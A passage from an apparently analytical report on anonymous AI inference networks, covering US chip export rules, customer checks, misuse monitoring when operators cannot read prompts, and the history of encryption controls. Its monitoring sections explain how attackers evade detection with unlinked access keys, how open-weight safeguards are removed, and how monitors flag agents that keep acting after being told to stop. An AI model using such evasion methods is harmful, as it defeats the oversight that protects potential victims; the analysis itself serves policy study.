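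The proposal covered services on which customers can run software they choose. A GPU marketplace fits this description, but a network that only answers prompts with a fixed list of models probably doesn't. The rule therefore might not have covered Darkbloom or Cocoon even if it had been finalized.

The customer checks introduced in 2026 came through export controls instead. In January, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing sales to China of chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, having previously presumed it would refuse them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires the exporter to describe how the buyer will screen its own customers and to list any intended remote users located or headquartered in one of eight places, including China, Iran and Russia. Morgan Lewis' *Key US export controls considerations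 for global data center projects* (2026) notes that the government also promised "rigorous security and reporting requirements" for chip licenses in some Middle Eastern countries.

The January rule requires buyers to limit rented access for both training and inference, and the list of remote users has no minimum size. The list covers people who rent the infrastructure, but not members of the public who use a chatbot running on it.

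One customer rule in the license conditions could indirectly limit which models reach anonymous networks. If the buyer rents out the chips, neither the buyer nor its tenants may transfer the weights of models trained on them to users not disclosed in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would prevent a Chinese lab from publishing the weights of a model it trained on such chips. BIS may not intend that reading, and it would have trouble punishing a lab in China except by refusing later licenses.

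None of this applied to a Chinese company that rented chips in a country such as Malaysia. BIS concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The Remote Access Security Act, a bill the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would give the Commerce Department explicit power over remote access.

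The interim final rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, reaches remote users through the chips instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the aim was to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a license if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, have headquarters in Macau or in a group of arms-embargoed countries that includes China. If the data center begins to serve such companies after the chips arrive, its owner or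 operator, or another party making the transfer, must get the license. Data centers that already served them have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get one or "face future export restrictions". Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt.

### How much computing power is significant

The line is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it works with. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

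TPP of one H200 ≈ 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800

chips needed to reach the line ≈ 12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760

The older H100 has the same TPP. Reaching the threshold would take almost 2,300 of Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming cards, which each have a TPP of about 5,300.

This threshold is high. TPP measures the chips' speed, not how long a tenant uses them, so a tenant just below the threshold could run 760 chips all year. Those chips would perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for training, in 77 days at perfect efficiency, or in a little over six months at a more realistic 40 percent. The same number of H100s could hold 42 copies of Kimi K3, at the earlier estimate of 18 cards per copy.

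A tenant of 20,000 H100s is 26 times over the threshold, while a user of one is at about 0.13 percent of it. If chips rent for $2 an hour, a tenant at the threshold pays about $13 million a year under a contract that both sides' lawyers have read. An identity check adds almost nothing to that cost or to what the provider already knows. Someone who rents one chip for an afternoon may be a student with a credit card, and to identify that person, a government would have to identify everyone else who rents at that scale.

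### Who in a network counts as a provider

The November rule depends on what a party knows. Under US export law, being aware that something is highly probable counts as knowing it, and willfully avoiding the facts is evidence of that awareness. A company therefore can't be sure of escaping liability by designing a network that never reveals its customers' identities. But officials would have to show it was aware that a covered company was probably getting more than 12 million TPP, which is much harder than showing that it served customers it couldn't identify.

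Node operators fit Egan and Heim's definition of a compute provider, an entity that gives access to computing power and infrastructure, but their threshold would exclude nearly all node operators. BIS could try to cover them as a group, because its rule adds up "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Software that spreads jobs over thousands of machines does balance workloads, but BIS would still have to argue that a room in someone's home counts as a data center. It also could not count machines without advanced chips, which probably excludes Macs.

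An operator also has little ability to identify customers. In a sealed network, the operator may see no information about the customer, and on a GPU marketplace, the marketplace holds the customer's account. Officials could fine an operator they managed to find, but a fine for failing to identify a customer makes little sense if the operator had no way to do so.

The gateway is the most promising place for a customer check because it has the accounts, takes the payments and can add up one customer's use across many machines. OpenRouter, for example, is a company with an address and could comply. But the 2024 proposal might not have covered it, because it doesn't own the chips and its customers generally choose from models that others have loaded. The November rule applies to it indirectly at best. A data center that supplies a gateway could be giving a Chinese company "indirect" access, so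 it has reason to ask the gateway who its large customers are. If those customers paid through a system like zkAPI, the gateway couldn't say who they were.

Someone who only writes and publishes **the network's software** supplies no computing power and has no customers to identify, so none of these definitions fits them. Whether they are liable is a question for other areas of law, as in the cases against mixer developers. Few of the networks discussed so far have developers who only write and publish software. The teams behind Cocoon and Darkbloom also operate the service, so they could comply with a customer rule.

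A token issuer pays for computing without providing it. Bittensor's records, for instance, show which wallets receive new tokens but not who owns them. A government can fine an issuer that is a registered company or foundation, but the fine may not change who gets paid if token holders set the payment formula by vote.

Exchanges that turn tokens into ordinary money already have to identify their customers much as banks do, in the US and the EU, although they are not compute providers under any of these definitions. An operator with a rack of chips has to pay for electricity and will probably sell tokens to do it, which gives the exchange a name to go with the wallet. This is much less likely to identify someone who earns a few dollars a month from an idle computer and never sells, or a customer who got tokens without using an exchange. The exchange also doesn't learn what the machine was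 running or for whom.

Customer rules therefore apply to some parts of these networks, mostly because of laws written to regulate money or chips. No rule examined here requires anyone to identify a person who sends a few thousand prompts through an anonymous network. The fourth premise is right about that person but wrong about a Chinese company that wants a thousand chips, because the company's supplier needs a license even if the company never looks at a prompt.

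### The cost of checking everyone

A legislature could close the gap by requiring gateways and marketplaces to identify every customer, however small. If each check cost $1, a customer renting a $2-an-hour chip for one hour would pay 50 percent more. That would be more of a nuisance than a barrier, and returning customers would pay for the check only once.

The loss of privacy is a more serious drawback. People ask chatbots about illnesses and legal trouble, and some have good reason to fear their own government. Customer records also leak, as NEAR AI's did in November. A universal rule would require small companies with uneven security to store many more such records, perhaps including copies of passports.

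As a compromise, the cryptography behind zkAPI could in principle let customers prove to the gateway that a trusted company has checked their identity, without revealing that identity. This would make it possible to exclude people on a sanctions list without a central record of who asked what. Identifying a culprit after misuse would still require a way to undo the anonymity, and many people who want such networks would refuse to use one with that feature.

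### Borrowed names

A customer check is only as reliable as the identity it is based on. A company that wants to hide its identity usually puts another company in front. The November rule therefore requires data centers and exporters to look into direct and indirect ownership. In *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026), lawyers had already advised exporters to trace their customers' ultimate owners.

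Many chips seem to have got past earlier checks. SemiAnalysis counted more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips that reached China (reported in AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). If 20,000 H100s draw 25 megawatts, 1.5 gigawatts is enough to power about 1.2 million H100s. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips (Stan, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, 2026). These were large purchases of physical goods by registered companies, which ought to be the easiest customers to check.

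An individual who wants one chip can get around identity checks more easily, because a friend or a paid stranger can open the account. Checks would still help, because a borrowed name gives the police somebody to question, which an unlinked access key does not. People who lend their names also take a risk, and may want money for it. A careful criminal would probably still get through, so the checks would work mainly against careless ones.

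### Where the displaced customers go

Even an identity check that works may only send customers to anonymous services. If regulated services require a passport and anonymous ones don't, the people with the most to hide have the most reason to switch, and the regulated services keep the customers who were never a concern. Some lawful users would switch too, which would bring the anonymous networks more revenue and make any one user harder to identify.

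This objection is strong for the user of one chip, who has many alternatives, including a computer at home, but much weaker for large tenants. Suppose a tenant at the November line ran a model with 37 billion active weights on 760 chips at a tenth of their peak speed. The chips would produce about 175 billion tokens a day, two to four times what Phala handled for OpenRouter before the two stopped working together. A customer that size could not go unnoticed on a network like Phala's, and would have to persuade the network's managers to expand.

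Early signs from the November rule fit this. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since BIS issued the rule. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese labs may train more of their models in China and use overseas chips for inference. In that case the work would move between data centers rather than to strangers' computers. Two and a half weeks is too short to know, though, and delayed contracts may still go ahead if BIS grants licenses.

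Displacement to another country is a familiar problem, and the US has some ways to respond. Stan lists import restrictions and new license rules among the penalties Commerce may use against countries that tolerate evasion. These threats could influence a government that wants to keep its data centers supplied. They have much less effect on a network whose machines are spread across dozens of countries, none of which earns much from it.

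A more direct test of whether customers move to decentralized services came in June 2026, when a US government order led Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models. Customers needed an alternative, and decentralized services were available. Traffic is better evidence of a move than the price of those services' crypto tokens, because traders buy tokens when they expect demand, and the price can rise before any new customer arrives. In November, five months after the order, services with sealed hardware carried at most 0.5 percent of the model tokens that passed through OpenRouter.

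That figure rules out a large, lasting move to such services among OpenRouter's customers. It doesn't rule out a move that lasted only a few weeks, or a small one, since a fivefold rise from 0.1 percent would fit under it. Customers also had little reason to switch, because decentralized networks didn't have the weights for Anthropic's newest models and couldn't offer them either. Customers who needed a substitute could use a closed model from OpenAI or Google, or an open-weight model from an ordinary host, and keep the speed and support they were used to. An order restricting open-weight models on ordinary hosts would be a better test, because anonymous networks could then offer something that regulated services could not.

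## Misuse monitoring when the operator cannot read the prompts

Compute thresholds and customer checks have little effect on a person who sends a few thousand harmful prompts, so the company that runs the model has to catch that person. The remaining test of the fourth premise is whether the company can still do so once it can't read the prompts.

### How a company watches its own model

The most basic check examines one exchange at a time. A classifier, a program trained to recognize a type of content, scores the prompt or the answer, and the service blocks or flags anything that scores too high. According to Ansari, Google lets business customers adjust its filters for four categories, including harassment and dangerous content, but not its filter for child abuse material. Anthropic runs its filters on its own servers and can slow, suspend or end a customer's access.

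Companies also keep records for a limited time. OpenAI keeps business customers' records for 30 days by default, while Google keeps records for 90 days, or 60 for some of the most capable models. Staff can use the records to investigate a flagged account, and courts can demand them. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* notes that OpenAI had to hand over 20 million user chats in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. Such cases give law-abiding customers a reason to want services that keep no records.

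Records of past requests matter most when no single request looks harmful. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its coding tool against about 30 organizations. The hackers posed as a security firm testing its clients' defenses and split the attack into small technical tasks, most of which looked routine. Anthropic spent about ten days working out the extent of the campaign, and banned accounts as it found them. It could not have traced the campaign if it had judged each request separately and then deleted it.

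A simple calculation shows how much it helps to link requests. Suppose some weak warning sign appears in 5 percent of harmless exchanges and 50 percent of an attacker's. The chance that an ordinary user triggers it at least once in 20 exchanges is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent

A company that banned people after one warning would lose most of its customers. But an ordinary user has about a 1 in 90 million chance of triggering ten or more warnings in 20 exchanges, compared with 59 percent for the attacker.

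The calculation wrongly assumes that exchanges are independent. A professional security tester might trigger the sign all day, so companies have people read the flagged text before deciding what to do. The attacker can also avoid building up a count by sending the 20 requests under 20 unlinked access keys, such as those zkAPI provides. The company would then see 20 customers, about half of whom triggered the sign once, and would have no good way to distinguish them from everyone else who triggered it once.

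### A prompt that nobody reads can still be checked

It is easy to assume that if no person can read a prompt, nothing checks it. But a program can score a prompt and report only the score. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system based on this idea, called Private Safety Processing. It is for business customers whose prompts OpenAI has promised not to keep. OpenAI's existing checks for these customers judge each exchange separately, so they can miss an attack spread over many. The new system is designed to work as follows:

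1. The customer sends a prompt, and the existing automated checks examine that exchange.
2. The text stays on infrastructure that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store it on its own machines, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have.
3. Automated systems examine related exchanges together. They look for patterns such as repeated attempts to get past safeguards, coordination between accounts, or an AI agent that keeps acting after someone tells it to stop.
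4. If the systems find a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert but none of the text. The customer receives the full alert.
5. OpenAI decides whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate using its own records, and can choose to show OpenAI the text if it wants to appeal.

The one exception is apparent child sexual abuse material. US law requires AI companies to report it, so OpenAI keeps flagged images and has people review them.

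This design suits a bank that wants to catch a dishonest employee, because the bank and OpenAI both want the alert to work. It works less well if the customer itself is planning an attack, because the customer would hold the evidence and receive the full alerts, which could teach it what to avoid. OpenAI could still close the account, but it would have to rely on a category and a severity score. If the alert were wrong, an honest customer might have to reveal confidential text to prove it.

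Anthropic was stricter at first, requiring business customers to accept 30 days of data retention if they wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). In September Anthropic announced an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keeps the data in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys. Automated monitoring sends its alerts to the customer, and Anthropic's staff don't need to read anything.

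Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that eight members of a financial-sector risk group spent months working with Anthropic on the requirements. They wanted to know who would hold the data and the keys, what automated review could access, and when a person could look at the data. Large customers can evidently push a leading AI company to give up some of its access to their data.

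Both schemes mainly restrict what the company's staff can see in stored records. OpenAI's Private Inference also restricts what the company can see while the model is running. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the system runs the model inside sealed, attested hardware. 凤凰网's *OpenAI测试私密推理功能* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing it with a small group of customers on November 25, and that it was in alpha with no price yet. If the text is readable only inside that hardware, any program that checks the text has to run there too, or on the customer's side.

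A check inside the seal can add little computation. Under the rule of two operations per weight per token, a classifier with 1 billion weights would add about 3 percent to the computation of a model with 37 billion active weights. The harder problems are organizational. Tetali, the engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists appeals, incidents and software updates among them in the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*. Attackers keep finding new ways around filters, so a company has to keep changing them. Each change alters the code's fingerprint, and customers then have to check that the new version doesn't also copy their prompts.

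### Who decides which code runs

An attestation identifies the code inside the sealed environment, but someone still has to judge whether that code is acceptable. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, proposes using attestation to enforce safety rules. Sealed software could send every request through access controls, filters and an audit log, and a regulator could verify this without reading anybody's chats. Gloria Z concludes that verification may not require giving up privacy.

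Sealed hardware can prove that a filter is absent as easily as it can prove that one is running. Checks inside the hardware therefore work only if whoever decides which code may run has a reason to require them.

The owner of a closed model can require a misuse filter even when the model runs on someone else's machine. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how an AI company could do this without giving the machine's owner the weights. The company encrypts the weights and approves a particular version of the software. The machine receives the decryption key only after attestation confirms that it is running that version. If the approved version includes a misuse filter and someone removes it, the software's fingerprint no longer matches, so the machine doesn't get the key and can't run the model.

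This protection works only if the weights are secret. Once a developer has published them, an operator can load them into any software, and there is no key to withhold. The teams behind Cocoon and Darkbloom control the software on their networks, so they could still require a filter without reading any prompts.

The teams behind Cocoon and Darkbloom have no obvious reason to run a misuse filter inside the sealed environment. Their customers come for privacy and low prices, and many would object to a filter even if it reported nothing. On a GPU marketplace, the customer usually chooses the software, and a customer who plans a crime will leave the filter out. On a network like Petals, each operator runs a separate copy of the program and can change it. A rule requiring filters inside the sealed environment could work on Cocoon or Darkbloom as they are now, but it would have little effect on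 an open network whose operators choose their own code.

The table compares how much ordinary monitoring could continue in each setting. The entries follow from the designs, assuming the sealed hardware works.

| Task | Ordinary host | Closed model in sealed hardware | Anonymous network with approved software | Machine whose user picks the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check one exchange | Yes | Yes, if the model's owner requires it | Yes, if the network's managers require it | Only if the user wants it |
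| Compare many exchanges | Yes, by account | Yes, by account | Difficult if customers use unlinked keys | No |
| Have a person read flagged text | Yes | Only if the customer shares it | Only if the user shares it | No |
| Ban the customer | Yes | Yes | Only until the customer gets a new key | No |

A government could give the managers a reason to use filters by making them a legal requirement, but none of the rules described so far does this. US law requires companies to report child abuse material they know about but not to search for it, so an operator who can't see any images learns of nothing it would have to report.

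If a new requirement added a filter to one network, anyone could download the same weights and start a rival network without it, though the rival would have to attract operators and customers. The filter would help most against casual misuse by people who don't know about the rival or don't bother to switch.

For a person using open weights on an anonymous network, the fourth premise is correct about the current rules. A legislature could change those rules for networks whose managers control the software, but probably only for checks on individual exchanges.

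### How well the available tools hold up

Ansari assessed twenty ways to govern inference, including identity checks on accounts, output filters, limits on how fast a customer can send requests, and attestation. For fifteen of them, at least one major provider was already using the underlying technology in production, though that doesn't mean they work well enough to enforce a law.

Ansari then assessed how well each of the twenty tools would work against different opponents. The main comparison for anonymous networks is between a user who misbehaves on someone else's service and a deployer, who runs the service. The table shows how many tools Ansari rated adequate against each.

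| Opponent | Low capability | Medium capability | High capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| User of a service | 13 | 6 | 3 |
| Deployer running the service | 9 | 2 | 0 |

Ansari rated seventeen tools inadequate against a highly capable deployer on the level of a state, three partly effective and none fully effective. A state can run a model on its own machines, where no outside company meters the requests, filters the answers or closes the account.

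A person who rents out a rack of graphics processors is far less capable than a state but can still turn off a filter, so the medium column is a better guide to anonymous networks. In that column, only attestation and a system that cryptographically signs an agent's actions remain adequate. Both rely more on cryptography than on the deployer's good will. They can show which software or model is running, but they don't stop a deployer from running a different one for customers who never ask for proof.

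The exact numbers have limited reliability. Ansari is the paper's only author and assigned all the ratings. To test agreement, a second rater scored seven of the twenty tools for readiness and matched Ansari exactly on five. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, the agreement score was 0.74 when near misses counted as partial agreement and 0.53 when they didn't. Seven tools are too few to say much about the other thirteen. The second rater also rated only readiness, so the table above depends on Ansari's judgment alone.

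The evidence about companies' products dates from May 2026, and some of it is already out of date. Ansari found that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documented confidential inference as a feature of its service, and estimated that attested inference was two to three years away from wide use. OpenAI was testing it with customers six months later. Attestation's adequate rating was based on the assumption that such products would arrive, which OpenAI's test makes more plausible. The main pattern remains that the tools are less effective when the person running the model is the one who wants to misuse it.

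### What happens to safeguards after a download

Casper and colleagues (2026) review open technical problems in managing the risks of open-weight models. They give three reasons why safeguards for closed models don't carry over: anyone can modify open weights, use them without oversight, and spread copies that nobody can recall.

Ansari separates safeguards by where they operate. Some are in the weights, such as a trained tendency to refuse harmful requests. Some are in the surrounding software, such as a rule that an agent must ask permission before it deletes files. The company hosting the model can also run a separate classifier, limit each account's use or suspend a customer. Someone who downloads the weights gets only the safeguards in them, and can remove those with further training.

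Without monitoring, a model loses most of the protection that a closed service relies on. Users can sometimes get past a hosted model's trained refusals, but a classifier may still catch them, or they may lose their account. Someone running a downloaded model can keep trying without anyone noticing. Users of GLM-5.3 may not even need to train it further, since simple techniques usually got past its safeguards in Anthropic's tests.

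A reputable cloud company that serves GLM-5.3 to named customers can restore the missing safeguards by adding its own classifier and banning people who misuse the model. These safeguards work well against anyone who stays with that host, because they don't depend on the weights. But a banned customer can use the same model elsewhere. Someone banned from a closed model can do this only if its developer also offers it through another company.

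### Is anyone misusing unmonitored models?

The published record of AI misuse is biased toward monitored services because AI companies report what they find on their own systems. Nobody collects similar reports for home computers or anonymous networks, so a lack of known cases there could mean either that misuse is rare or that nobody is looking for it.

Researchers have made a few direct observations. In June 2026 the security company Sysdig observed an attacker using a model server left exposed to the internet. This confirms that attackers use such servers, but one case can't show how often. SentinelLABS found 201 exposed servers with instructions to ignore safety rules. The instructions show that somebody wanted an unrestricted model, but not what people asked it to do, and some owners may have been researchers or hobbyists.

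A clearer case of serious misuse involved an open-weight model on an ordinary hosting service. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency response team, CERT-UA, described malware called LAMEHUG that used one of Alibaba's Qwen models to generate commands to run on infected computers. CERT-UA linked it, with moderate confidence, to a hacking group associated with Russian military intelligence. The malware reached the model through Hugging Face, which has user accounts and can close them, so the hackers apparently didn't think they needed an anonymous network.

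The Chinese hackers who used Anthropic's tool made a similar choice even though Anthropic was monitoring its use. They may have cared more about a model's quality or ease of use than about privacy. If so, that is a reason to expect less misuse of anonymous networks than their technical features suggest. This reason weakens as open-weight models improve, and it doesn't apply to people whose tasks an older model can already do.

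None of these cases involved a network with sealed hardware. The evidence shows that criminals and spies use AI models, including open-weight ones, as well as unguarded servers, but not that anonymous inference has enabled serious harm. This is only slightly reassuring, because many of these services, and the strongest open-weight hacking models, are still new.

### What investigators can see outside the model

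Even if every prompt is secret, most crimes leave evidence somewhere else. A hacker has to connect to the victim's systems, which may record the connection, and investigators can examine any malware left behind. The LAMEHUG malware contained its own prompts, so analysts with a copy could read them without help from the model's host. A fraudster has to contact victims and tell them where to send money, and the payment may lead to a bank account, an exchange or an accomplice.

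Police who identify a suspect in one of these ways may recover the prompts from the suspect's computer, because some apps for running models store them as plain text. Sealed hardware at the other end of the connection does not prevent this. Criminals can delete the files or use a program that doesn't save them, but many are not that careful.

Most of this evidence appears only after an attack has begun. It can help identify a culprit, and a company that detects an intruder early may limit the damage, but investigators can rarely use it to find someone who is still only asking a model questions. By contrast, a provider that hosts the model can notice a suspicious series of requests before there is a victim, and can see attempts that fail. Investigators who rely on victims' reports will also miss crimes that victims don't notice or are too embarrassed to report.

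Purchases can give earlier warning of misuse. A person who gets instructions for making a pathogen from a model still needs biological materials, equipment and somewhere to work, and may have to buy or rent them from businesses that can ask questions. Purchases give less warning of hacking, because an attacker who already has a computer and access to a model may need to buy little else.

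## What the conflict over encryption shows

The fifth premise is that governments cannot close or steer anonymous networks by acting on the people who build, supply and use them. Governments have the longest record of trying something similar with encryption. In the 1990s the US government tried to keep strong encryption out of ordinary products. Since then, governments have mostly tried to get access to encrypted data.

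### Export controls, PGP and the Clipper chip

In the early 1990s, Americans could legally use any encryption, but the law treated it as a munition. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that companies needed a State Department license to export a product containing encryption, and that even posting free encryption software on the internet required one. For mass-market software, the government readily approved only weak versions with 40-bit keys. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys, so there are about 1.1 trillion possible 40-bit keys and about 3.4 × 10^38 possible 128-bit keys. In 1995, a French student used about 120 workstations to find a 40-bit key by trial and error in eight days.

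In 1991, the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet, and federal investigators spent about three years considering whether he had broken export law. They closed the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book, because the government restricted the export of code on a disk but not on paper. Volunteers in Europe later scanned a printed version and rebuilt the program.

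The Clipper chip was the government's attempt at a compromise. AT&T was preparing to sell a device that encrypted telephone calls, and officials persuaded it to use a chip designed by the National Security Agency (NSA) instead. The government would be able to decrypt calls made with the chip, and companies could export it freely. As Blaze describes it, a call worked like this:

1. The two devices agreed on a new key for the call.
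2. Each chip sent a 128-bit "law enforcement access field". It contained the chip's serial number, an encrypted copy of the call's key, and a 16-bit checksum, a short number for detecting errors.
3. The receiving chip tested the checksum and refused to decrypt the call if it was wrong.
4. Police who had recorded the call could read the serial number and ask two agencies for one half each of that chip's own key. The two halves together unlocked the call's key.

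Blaze, who worked at AT&T's Bell Labs, found in 1994 that the receiving chip could check only the checksum. The checksum was 16 bits long, so a random field had a 1 in 65,536 chance of passing. A user could have a chip test random fields until it accepted one, which at 25 tries per second would take about 44 minutes on average. The other device would then accept the call, but police would find no usable key in the field.

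NIST (1994), the US standards agency, replied that the chip still met its basic design objective and that the scheme was voluntary. This was partly fair, because the flaw didn't expose honest users' calls. But critics had asked from the start why criminals would choose a system that the government had said it could decrypt. AT&T was the only company that built a full product on the chip.

Meanwhile Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written. The State Department told him he needed a license to publish the code and an academic paper about it, though it later dropped its claim to the paper. He sued, and in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for him by two votes to one. The court held that source code can be a form of expression because programmers write it for people to read as well as for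 computers. It also held that the export rules violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech because they let officials block the code's publication at their own discretion, with no firm deadline and no review by a court.

According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew its ruling, but the government loosened the rules before the rehearing, and the judges sent the case back to a lower court in April 2000. Under the new rules, published in January 2000, companies could export most consumer products with strong encryption after a single technical review, and anyone could post encryption source code online after notifying the government.

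### Why the controls failed, and what they delayed

The failure was technical in part because encryption is published mathematics, and one leaked copy of a program is enough to supply the world. Clipper also required special hardware, including an AT&T device that cost more than $1,000, when ordinary computers were becoming fast enough to encrypt in software. A longer checksum would have fixed the flaw Blaze found, but neither of these problems.

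American companies had to sell products with weak encryption abroad, while foreign competitors could sell strong encryption. Few foreign customers wanted a telephone whose encryption keys the US government held, and online shopping couldn't grow without encryption that people trusted. This commercial pressure probably explains the timing of the change better than the court cases do.

No binding decision in Bernstein's favor existed when the government gave way, so it is easy to exaggerate the role of the constitutional challenge. In April 2000, three months after the new rules, a second appeals court held that source code is protected speech, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger. Still, the lawsuits made the old policy harder to defend, and officials may have changed it to avoid losing in the Supreme Court.

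The controls failed as a way to keep encryption from skilled criminals, but they partly succeeded as a way to delay the spread of default encryption. Blaze writes that the threat of losing an export license discouraged companies from building strong encryption into their products and standards while engineers were designing the web. A determined person could get PGP, but most people's email and calls stayed unprotected for years.

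That delay continued to harm security after the policy ended because some software still supported the weak export versions. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick browsers and many websites into using them. Judging by the 1990s, a government might discourage mainstream apps from adopting anonymous inference but have little effect on people willing to seek it out.

### Apple, Britain and the European Union

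After a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California, the FBI wanted to open one attacker's iPhone. In February 2016 a federal judge ordered Apple to write software that would remove the limits on guessing the phone's passcode. A four-digit passcode has only 10,000 possibilities, which a computer could try in about 13 minutes at 80 milliseconds per guess. Apple refused, arguing that the same software would endanger other phones. The FBI dropped the case in March after an outside company got into the phone, so no higher court decided whether the order was lawful. The Justice Department's inspector general later found that the FBI had not asked all its technical experts before going to court, and that one of them knew a contractor was close to a solution.

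The British government used a different power in 2025 when it gave Apple a technical capability notice, which requires a company to maintain the ability to help investigators. The dispute concerns Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that keeps the keys to a user's online backups on that user's own devices, so Apple can't read the backups. Apple stopped offering it to new British users in February 2025. After American officials objected, Britain reportedly withdrew the notice and issued one that covers only British users. Apple has challenged that notice too, according to *Apple fights the UK's narrowed iCloud backdoor order* (Constantin, 2026).

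For almost two years the government refused to say whether any notice existed. On November 19, 2026, a tribunal that hears national security cases confirmed that one did (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). The tribunal has not ruled on whether the notice is lawful and expects to hear that question in the first half of 2027. *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026) reports that the feature remains available in other countries, but that people who already use it in Britain will have to turn it off, though Apple had apparently set no deadline.

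Britain has therefore managed to influence a product, because Apple has millions of customers there and did not want to leave or break the law. Britons can still keep Apple from reading their backups by encrypting the files with another program first. Telegram or Phala might likewise withdraw private inference from one country under pressure, but people there could look for another network.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a law that could have required messaging services to search for child sexual abuse material, even in end-to-end encrypted messages, which only the sender and recipient can read. In practice, services would have had to search encrypted messages on users' devices. By late November 2026 negotiators had provisionally excluded encrypted messages, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026). A temporary law lets companies search other messages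 voluntarily until April 2028.

That exclusion was not secure. Germany's bar association warned on December 2 that a new proposal from the Irish presidency of the EU Council would delete the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* that this could allow companies to scan messages on the device before encrypting them. The digital rights campaigner Breyer (2026) writes in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate* that nearly 600 scientists had signed a letter against indiscriminate scanning. Negotiators had scheduled talks for December 8 and were still divided on important points.

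The proposal stalled because the European Parliament and several governments objected to what it would do to private messages, even though the EU can regulate every large messaging company that operates in Europe. Anonymous networks could benefit from the same objection even if officials can find everyone who runs them.

### The argument of "Keys Under Doormats"

The best-known case against giving governments built-in access comes from Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *Keys Under Doormats*. The fifteen authors include Blaze and several inventors of modern cryptography. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

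1. Secure systems now delete the key to a message soon after use, so a thief who breaks in later cannot read old messages. Built-in access would require someone to keep a way of decrypting them.
2. Access features make software more complicated, and complicated software has more security flaws. Secrecy about how police use the features makes those flaws harder to find.
3. Whoever holds the means to decrypt everyone's messages becomes an extremely attractive target.
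4. If one government gets access, others will demand it, and nobody has a workable way to decide which governments may read whose messages.

They conclude that governments cannot require such access on a large scale without making everyone less secure. Clipper is good evidence for the second premise, since the NSA's designers overlooked a simple flaw. The third gained support in 2024, when hackers linked to China broke into American telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. Britain's demand illustrates the fourth, because it alarmed the intelligence chief of Britain's closest ally.

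These premises show that access adds risk, but the conclusion also depends on how large the risk is and how useful the access is. By default, Apple holds the keys to iCloud backups and can give police the contents when the law requires it. Many people accept that risk in return for help when they forget a password.

Law-enforcement agencies answer that they want only to keep the powers they already have. The British government argues that a judge can authorize a search of a home or a car, and that "the online world is no different." James Comey, then director of the FBI, warned in 2014 that investigations were "going dark" because officers with a warrant could no longer read what they had seized. He thought companies could find a safe design if they tried.

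In 2018, two officials at Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, proposed that messaging companies secretly add an officer to a conversation as an extra participant, leaving the encryption itself intact. Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp were among those who signed a letter opposing the proposal the next year. The signatories objected that the app would have to deceive its users about who was in the conversation, which would undermine trust in every such app.

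According to Martin, the GCHQ officials also argued that criminals would not simply change services once they knew about such a scheme. Some criminals had moved to specialized encrypted phones, but those phones gave the police an opportunity.

### EncroChat and Anom

EncroChat sold modified phones for about €1,000 each and charged about €1,500 for a six-month subscription. In 2020 French and Dutch investigators gained control of its servers in France and used them to install malware on the phones. The malware copied messages from the phones, so the investigators didn't have to break the encryption. After about two months EncroChat noticed and told its customers to throw their phones away.

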